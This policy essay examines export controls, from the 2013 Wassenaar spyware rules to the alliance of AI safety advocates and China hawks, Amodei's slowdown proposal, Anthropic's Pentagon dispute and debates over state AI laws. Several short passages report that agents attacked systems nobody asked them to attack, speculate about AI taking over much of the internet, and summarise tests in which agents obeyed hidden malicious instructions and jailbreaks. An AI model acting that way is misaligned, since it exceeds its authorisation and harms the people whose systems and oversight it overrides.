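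Security researchers also have to defeat a device's protections to test them. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program. To get it repaired, she writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw, and sends it to the company with an explanation of how it works. The exploit fits the definition of intrusion software, and her explanation could count as technology for developing it. Explaining the flaw to a foreign colleague in her own office could be a deemed export. Companies also hire penetration testers to look for weaknesses by attacking their networks, and some of the testers' tools create and deliver exploits automatically.

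The definition described what a program did, but the campaigners cared about who used it and against whom. A police force hacking a journalist and a security tester hacking a willing client may use nearly identical code.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, defended the controls in 2015. After studying sales brochures and technical documents, it concluded that the new rules applied to a narrow set of products marketed for intelligence work, although it accepted that the intrusion wording was broader than most entries on the list. This was a reasonable account of what the members had intended, but it gave researchers little protection because licensing officials could read the same words more broadly.

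In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to implement the Wassenaar controls. It would have required a licence to export the controlled items anywhere except Canada, and BIS planned to refuse most applications for products that used flaws unknown to the software's maker. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes a "vocal protest" from the technology industry and security researchers. European Union members had put the same Wassenaar entries into effect months earlier with much less trouble, which suggests that the American version was a large part of the problem.

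In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker retreated, saying the United States had asked the other members to remove the controls on technology for developing intrusion software. A 2016 Carnegie Endowment commentary expressed regret that the dispute had sometimes obscured the human-rights problem, which remained unsolved. The members kept the controls, but in December 2017 they added notes exempting the reporting of software flaws and responses to cyberattacks. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, point out that the notes do not clearly exempt penetration-testing tools. The United States put its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the agreement, with an exception for legitimate security work.

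### What happened to spyware sales

Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, collected the European Union's licensing figures. From 2015 to 2021, governments reported between 7 and 25 licences a year for intrusion-software systems. In 2017, the only year with refusals listed by type, they granted 16 licences and refused 13. That refusal rate is high, but the figures don't show which products these were, and some may have been penetration-testing tools. The figures also omit sales that companies never attempted or made without a licence.

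Some companies moved, including FinFisher, the seller of FinSpy, which reportedly shifted work to offices in countries outside the arrangement. Others stayed and complied. One European maker of network surveillance systems said that being subject to controls could bring more political and economic support from its government, though campaigners had not wanted licensing to serve as an endorsement.

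Spyware export controls are probably weakened more by governments approving sales than by companies escaping to unregulated countries. SIPRI found 43 spyware makers, more than half of them in India, Israel and Italy. India and Italy are members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Israel follows its control lists in its own law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. But Israel's defence ministry licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, and Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to sell its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Under Wassenaar guidelines, governments should consider human rights when they license weapons, but there is no equivalent advice for the list that includes spyware.

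Campaigners have had more success when they won rules specifically about human rights. Since 2015 Switzerland has had to refuse an export licence for surveillance technology if there is reason to believe the buyer will use it for repression. In 2021 the European Union gave its members power to control exports of unlisted surveillance tools on human-rights grounds, though as of September 2025 Bromley and Maletta had found no report of an exporter having to apply for a licence under this power. The Wassenaar list has become harder to change since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia is a member and must consent to every change.

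The United States later took a different approach, putting NSO and three other companies on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in November 2021. It added Intellexa and related companies in 2023. That year, President Biden also barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. In 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies connected with Intellexa, saying Intellexa's spyware had been used against Americans, including officials. Bromley and Maletta say these measures are widely credited with hurting the companies, especially in combination. Because the measures named companies instead of describing software, they did not restrict ordinary researchers.

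None of those American measures depended on the 2013 agreement. Without it, Britain could have kept controlling some spyware through the old encryption rules, and the United States could still have blacklisted NSO once spyware threatened its own officials. Researchers would have avoided years of uncertainty. But the agreement's defenders can point to Germany, where campaigners filed a criminal complaint in 2019 accusing FinFisher of selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The company became insolvent in 2022 while under investigation, and prosecutors charged four former executives in 2023. The prosecutors relied on the European licensing requirement that followed from the 2013 agreement, and would have had a much weaker case without it.

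## The alliance of AI safety advocates and China hawks

AI safety advocates have worked alongside China hawks since about 2019, on research, congressional testimony and a series of chip bills. By comparison, EFF's staff negotiated over one wiretap bill, and human-rights groups won one set of spyware controls. The safety advocates and China hawks have no joint organisation, and they want different things from the same rules.

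### Why both groups want chip limits

Safety advocates want few organisations to be able to build frontier models. Each additional developer could skip tests or lose control of a system, and gives the others another competitor to race against. They also want time, because models are improving faster than the methods for making them do what their developers intend.

China hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. In September 2022, three weeks before the first general chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next administration talks similarly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two Republicans,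 Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, who wrote the AI Overwatch Act, gave similar warnings the same week (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

Both groups also depend on the claim that compute determines who can build the best models. Many people doubted this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost little to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that the doubters had mistaken a long-running fall in costs for something new. CNAS (2025) argued that a country with more compute can train better models, run more copies of them and do more experiments, so its advantage tends to grow.

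Safety advocates would spend at least part of that advantage on going more slowly, which is where they part from the hawks.

### The people, the money and the bills

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Preventing an AI catastrophe is one of its main goals. It has also paid for AI research at CNAS and at RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

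In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET proposed that the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so that China would keep depending on democracies for advanced chips. The US export rule of October 2022 did much of what they had asked. By then Khan and Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET researcher, were working at the National Security Council. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had also served in the White House before becoming president of RAND. Chhabra later joined Anthropic to lead its national security policy. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argues that Chinese cloud companies already serve their country's security agencies and will obviously offer them AI too.

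These public grants and job moves show that safety advocates and hawks shared staff and a funder, but not that the funder wrote the rules. Sullivan and his colleagues had their own reasons for wanting a lead over China, and would probably have restricted chips in some form anyway. The researchers most likely contributed by telling officials which machines and chips to restrict.

Anthropic has argued for both causes since at least July 2023. That month Amodei advised a Senate committee to require safety tests of new models, and to secure the supply of chips to keep the American lead and keep AI away from bad actors. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for "strong export controls" in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, testified that June to the House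 committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports both AI safeguards and chip controls.

The alliance has also worked on legislation. Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act of 2025, a bill from Banks and Elizabeth Warren that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it in that year's defence bill, but negotiators took it out. The Center for AI Safety supports Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, which Amodei endorsed in November 2026 along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

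According to an opinion article in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, Anthropic uses export controls as a "rhetorical cudgel" to justify regulation that would entrench its own position. Anthropic does ask for export controls and regulation together, but the record does not show that one is a pretext for the other. The company also paired them in 2023, when it was far from leading the market.

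Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the contest with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen used it to argue against AI safety rules. This is a problem for safety advocates, because the same premise helps their opponents. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that a winner-takes-all view has taken hold in Washington. Perhaps it has, but that view does not settle even chip policy, since Huang says that selling chips to China is how America stays ahead.

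### Amodei's case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) makes the fullest argument for combining the two aims. Amodei said two things had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, he was alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that a more capable group might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

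He does not want to halt training. He thinks companies should first take enough time to make each model safe. Outside evaluators, working inside the companies with access like an employee's, should confirm that they have done so. Companies in democracies should then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments should try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

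His argument about China runs as follows:

1. Developers need more time to make advanced AI safe.
2. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.
3. A Chinese lead would be dangerous. Those projects might lose control of their systems, and if they did not, China could dominate democracies militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones".
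4. American companies can therefore slow down only as far as their lead allows.
5. Keeping chips, chipmaking equipment and rented compute from China, and stopping distillation, protects the lead and so makes room for a slowdown.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Step 4 shows why he needs export controls to get that time. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow down work that would take them 24 months at full speed.

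| Extra time American companies take | Where China ends up at full speed | Cut in China's pace needed to finish level | Cut needed to preserve the six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Level | None | 20% |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 17% | 33% |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 38% | 50% |

America's lead alone allows a slowdown of six months. Anything longer requires China to slow down too, either because it lacks chips or because it has agreed to. Slowing Chinese progress by a sixth looks achievable, but slowing it by half would be hard, given how well Chinese models have kept up under export controls. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down if American progress did, even without new rules.

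### Testing the other steps

The third step is vague about what a lead means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy, engineers and trained soldiers to build and use drones, and China is strong in several of these. Bauschard's example of cyberattacks supports a narrower version of the argument that works better. If China could attack American weapons and infrastructure this way and the United States could not detect or repair the damage, that gap would matter whatever the state of Chinese drone factories.

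Bauschard also finds a contradiction between Amodei's fear that advanced AI will escape human control and his passage on China, where the same systems obey the Chinese state. The two fears are compatible because Amodei presents them as alternatives, in which the Chinese projects either lose control of their AI or keep it. But evidence for either one is evidence against the other. The more likely it is that nobody can control such a system, the less China gains by building it first, and the more reason Beijing has to want a slowdown of its own.

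Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. He also doubts that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, as Amodei puts it, given how many incidents they have disclosed. Both objections are fair, but Chinese projects could still go on at full speed. Developers who take the danger seriously may keep racing because they expect their rivals to, which is roughly what American developers have done.

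A large American lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. This risk is speculative, but so is Chinese domination, and a policy designed to widen the lead has to allow for both.

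The argument is weakest after its fifth step. Export controls might make it possible to slow down without losing the lead to China, but nothing in the argument makes anyone slow down. Hawks can accept the controls and still reject a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea within days because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Their objection uses Amodei's second and third steps against his first. Once people accept that falling behind China would be a disaster, any slowdown seems to put the lead at risk.

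Amodei's commercial position gives critics another reason to doubt him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition pushes companies towards recklessness, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to go public. A limit on every company's pace could help whichever one is ahead. However, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favourably.

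In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. Amodei still wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he still thinks a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. But his tone about China had changed a little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer to the China objection as being that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is a better argument for safety rules than the strict limit in step 4, under which every report of a good Chinese model would be a reason to cut the precautions.

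### What safety advocates gained

The chip limits are the largest gain safety advocates have made from the alliance. They had no other way to restrict Chinese developers and could not have passed the limits alone. They also got several things they asked for in 2026. Amodei's September essay called for action against smuggling and remote access to overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule two months later.

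Congress was already moving, as it had been with EFF and the wiretap law. The House had passed its bill on rented compute in January, so the essay should not get credit. The advocates' own influence is easier to see in technical matters, such as IAPS's estimates of what location checks would cost. When the President disagreed with them and allowed H200 sales to China, neither they nor the hawks stopped him.

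The timing strengthens their case for having tried controls. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years. If he is right, controls that work for only a few years would still be very valuable.

Safety advocates also won the attention of people who would have ignored a warning about losing control of AI. Cotton, Mast and Banks, all conservative Republicans, took up chip proposals that safety organisations had helped to develop. Officials listened too, and after Amodei's first essay a White House accord with the industry recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

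### Sacks, the Pentagon and the company that wanted controls

Being hawkish about China did not make Anthropic popular with the administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks, who was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark described his fear of AI, also blamed Anthropic for the spread of state AI laws.

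Amodei replied a week later by listing his points of agreement with the administration, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But Sacks favoured selling more American chips abroad, so he and Amodei also disagreed about export controls. The hawks who shared Anthropic's view were mostly in Congress and the research centres.

The Pentagon contract soon caused more trouble. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Anthropic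 refused.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. He used a law that Congress passed in 2018, when it was worried about Russian and Chinese suppliers. He also designated the company under a second law, so two courts heard the dispute and reached opposite results.

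In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic from the start. JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes her March ruling, in which she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she struck down one designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and an order forbidding military contractors to do business with the company. Her main factual point, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

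A month later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

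The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a tool will work when it is needed. But a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually choose another supplier, and Hegseth went much further. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the Washington ruling stands, a safety limit that a company builds into its model or writes into its contract can count as a threat to national security.

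Anthropic's contract dispute with Hegseth was partly a result of the alliance. Anthropic went into military work because it wanted democracies to have powerful AI before their rivals did, and the dispute arose from that work. But they fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a company with no opinion about China could have refused the same terms. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a more direct case, because Anthropic had spent years asking for firm export controls and the Commerce Department then used export law against it. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* treats the order as an example of a permanent difficulty, that officials must choose between controlling too little and too much. A company that has argued mainly against controlling too little has fewer arguments to use when officials control too much.

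### More work for the intelligence agencies

To some extent, safety advocates invited the intelligence agencies' involvement. In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House to test models for national security risks and to open classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies. They had good reason, because only people with security clearances can properly judge whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets. Anthropic worked with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency that year on a filter for conversations that might reveal such secrets.

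By December 2026 the agencies' role had grown well beyond this to include classified tests of frontier models and possible NSA rules on AI research into cryptography. The alliance probably did not cause the NSA's plans, since the agency would have reacted to new code-breaking methods regardless of anyone's lobbying. But the alliance may have made classified testing seem like the natural way to check a model.

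Outside researchers cannot examine a classified test, and an agency that finds a weakness may prefer to exploit it rather than disclose it. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a useful counterweight. His example, METR, is a non-profit that publishes reviews of AI companies' safety claims. The National Research Council showed in 1996 that people with clearances could study secret evidence and still tell the public their conclusions.

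### How Chinese researchers heard the argument

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post like White House policy. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, quoted three researchers who expanded on the criticism. Xiang Ligang said Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while restricting its chips, compute and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source developers. *Science and Technology Daily* had responded the same way to an earlier Anthropic policy paper. Its article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that the company was urging tougher measures when it could have called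 for dialogue.

State newspapers choose their experts, so this is poor evidence of what Chinese researchers think. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes better evidence, a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently at DeepSeek. He published it on 13 September, and it spread widely. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year, and mourns this. He keeps going because other companies would build the same models if he stopped: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he especially fears Anthropic. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent.

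Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly agreed with Liu. Some called Amodei's warnings about AI risk alarmist and Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang concludes that the Chinese group in closest contact with American AI researchers is starting to think that only anti-Chinese ideology drives those researchers. One viral post and its comments cannot establish how common that belief is, but they show how the alliance can damage a safety advocate's credibility. People have a reason to discount warnings about a dangerous technology from someone who also wants to keep it from them.

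Liu also reasons much as Amodei does. Each thinks the other side will build the technology anyway and cannot be trusted with it, and each gives the other new evidence for that belief.

Export controls are only one cause of the distrust. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a general confidence in Beijing that the state could handle a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. American advocates would not have changed that confidence by staying silent about chips. Governments can also cooperate while restricting trade. Washington and its allies embargoed technology for the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and still signed arms treaties with it. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for AI incidents while the chip limits were in force. But officials can run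 a hotline by themselves, whereas common safety practices would require engineers like Liu to believe that the danger is real.

### Controls for their own sake, or a different alliance

Defenders of the alliance answer most of this by arguing that a control that reduces the danger is worth having, whoever else wants it. A data centre that never gets its chips cannot train a dangerous model, whether the senator who blocked the sale was worried about runaway AI or the Chinese navy. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Anthropic's safety record, supports the three chip bills based on what he knows of them. Safety advocates would also have very few policies left to support if they refused good ones because of who else backed them.

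The reply works best for rules that do one specific thing, such as a ban on selling a certain chip. It works less well for powers that officials can use as they like, because the result then depends on the officials' aims. The administration has already sold chip licences for a share of the revenue and switched off an American company's models. Hawks will also decide, at least in part, what happens to any lead the controls create. A safety advocate who supports a control should therefore ask whether it would still be worth having if the United States never slowed down. Limits on smuggling probably would be, since they keep the number of frontier developers small. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which says that democracies "must lead" in AI, argues for something much broader, and its value for safety depends on how those in the lead behave.

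Anton Leicht proposes that safety advocates instead join accelerationists, who favour fast AI development with few rules, in opposing the concentration of power over AI in the state. The two groups are bitter opponents, but neither wants an official to be able to shut down a model by private letter. Their shared argument might resemble the one in the rehearing petition, where Anthropic says, according to Law360, that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That prospect should worry accelerationists too.

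The encryption coalition of the 1990s was built in a similar way, and its members agreed on restraining the government but not on restraining companies. Leicht's coalition could probably win court review of emergency orders, but it would split over the first rule requiring a company to slow down.

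## How the argument about beating China has affected AI safety rules

Technology companies were using competition with China to resist regulation years before Amodei used it to argue for a slowdown. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Transformer also recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

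The argument about beating China can support almost any request. When the White House collected comments for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training and relief from state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's claim that in the global AI competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". That same month, Anthropic used the rivalry with China to argue for government testing of models.

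The finished plan, published that July, began by declaring a race for "global dominance" and gave each side some of what it wanted. It directed agencies to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state rules, but also to test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic, which also worried about China, said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

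California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message gave a reason other than competition with China: the bill singled out models by size and cost, so it might miss smaller models used in dangerous ways. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Fear of China was probably stronger by then, because DeepSeek had alarmed Washington in the meantime. SB 53's lighter requirements therefore explain his change of mind better than the China argument does.

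### Attempts to override state laws

As states began to regulate AI, opponents of their laws asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI race. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it because she thought it would leave children and artists unprotected from technology companies.

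That December, after another attempt to pass an override failed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress kept trying in 2026, but sponsors now offered federal rules in exchange. A June draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators proposed an override together with federal power to block the release of unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

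| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ten-year ban on most of them | None |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Three-year override | A framework that a safety group called too weak |
| July 2026 | Original FRONTIER Act | Uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments |
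| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws remain | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models |

The China argument was available throughout, so it cannot explain why the terms changed so much. There is also a reasonable case for national rules that does not depend on China. Fifty sets of requirements are a burden for a company wherever its rivals are, and a strong federal law could protect people in states that have no law of their own. The 2025 ban was hard to defend on those grounds because it did not replace the state laws with anything.

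### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The institute continued to study loss of control, so its work changed less than critics feared.

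The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI's new duties included looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

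In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, CAISI tested whether AI agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These are useful safety findings, but Lutnick presented them as a warning against relying on foreign AI.

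The security framing probably helped the American institute survive. Its testing continued even though the new administration had cancelled President Biden's AI order on its first day and had little interest in anything called safety. But the framing also gave officials a reason to examine Chinese models most closely, although American ones were more capable.

### Do secure laboratories protect the lead?

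Safety advocates also argue that some of their rules would help America compete. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that a data centre secure enough to keep a hostile AI from hacking its way out is also harder for Chinese spies to hack into. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and Alexander thinks no other political group has been as interested in such measures as safety advocates have. He also says that location checks on chips could help monitor a future treaty and would make smuggling harder in the meantime.

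This is right about theft, because an American company's lead in training a model is worth very little if China can copy the finished weights. But protecting a model from theft does not make it safe to use, and SB 53 requires companies to describe their security without setting a standard for it. Tighter security can also interfere with other safety measures, because a company that fears spies has a reason to keep out independent evaluators and discourage employees from talking to outsiders.

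### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the idea of a race with China towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks that it is inaccurate, and that if enough people believe it they may bring the race about. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that he wrote with three co-authors, including Transformer's editor. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for AI safety work.)

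Much of the evidence comes from Chinese policy:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is mostly about getting AI into industry.
- The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
- Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would need.
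- Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) adds that Beijing discouraged its developers from buying Nvidia's H200, even though it was better than any chip they could get at home. A country that put having the best possible models above everything else would have bought the chips.

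These facts are evidence against a Chinese crash programme for AGI, but much weaker evidence against rivalry in general. Beijing may have refused the H200 because it expects a long contest and does not want to depend on its opponent. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they are pursuing AGI, regardless of what is in the five-year plan. Chinese state hackers have used American AI against American targets. Alexander, who accepts that there is a race, describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind on models and winning by putting them into factories, robots and drones sooner. An American general would have good reason to worry about that strategy even if Chinese officials had no interest in AGI.

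How much safety rules could set the United States back depends on which of these two kinds of race it is in. If both countries were racing towards a single decisive invention, a delay of a few months could be disastrous. If China instead means to follow closely and use AI widely, a few months' delay in training the next American model matters much less, and rules that discourage hospitals and factories from using AI could matter more.

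### What safety rules cost

Alexander tried to estimate the delay from the main safety proposals of 2025, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they found. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6, then unreleased, to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent in all. He added another 1 per cent for future demands such as outside audits.

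He also estimated that America had ten times China's compute, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. If compute grows at a steady rate, we can calculate from those figures how much a rise in training costs would shorten the lead.

| Added cost of training | Compute advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
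| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The 1 per cent figure is a guess based on conversations, but even if Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would set the US back by a month at most. By his account, letting China buy advanced American chips freely could cut the US compute advantage to about twofold, which on the same assumptions would set the US back by 8 to 17 months. He points out that David Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race while also favouring chip sales.

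Mandatory waiting could reduce the lead more than testing would. A compulsory one-month review could take a full month off the lead, but usually wouldn't, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, however, a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model internally would increasingly delay its research as well as its sales. Alexander accepts that much stronger rules could slow American AI substantially, and says this would be a fair objection to them.

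Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests the same trade-off in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He says it depends on three assumptions:

1. A lead gained by deregulating will last.
2. Regulation slows innovation a great deal.
3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure overall.

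He counters the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He counters the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. In response to the third, he says that deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier to carry out, and could eventually lead countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

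Abiri's point about the lead is strong, but it also weakens the case for some safety rules. If Chinese developers match American models within months and publish the weights, an American rule against helping people make weapons will protect the public only until the Chinese version appears. Domestic rules are more useful against accidents inside American companies, where the most capable systems are. Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, and cleaner cars are not much like frontier models.

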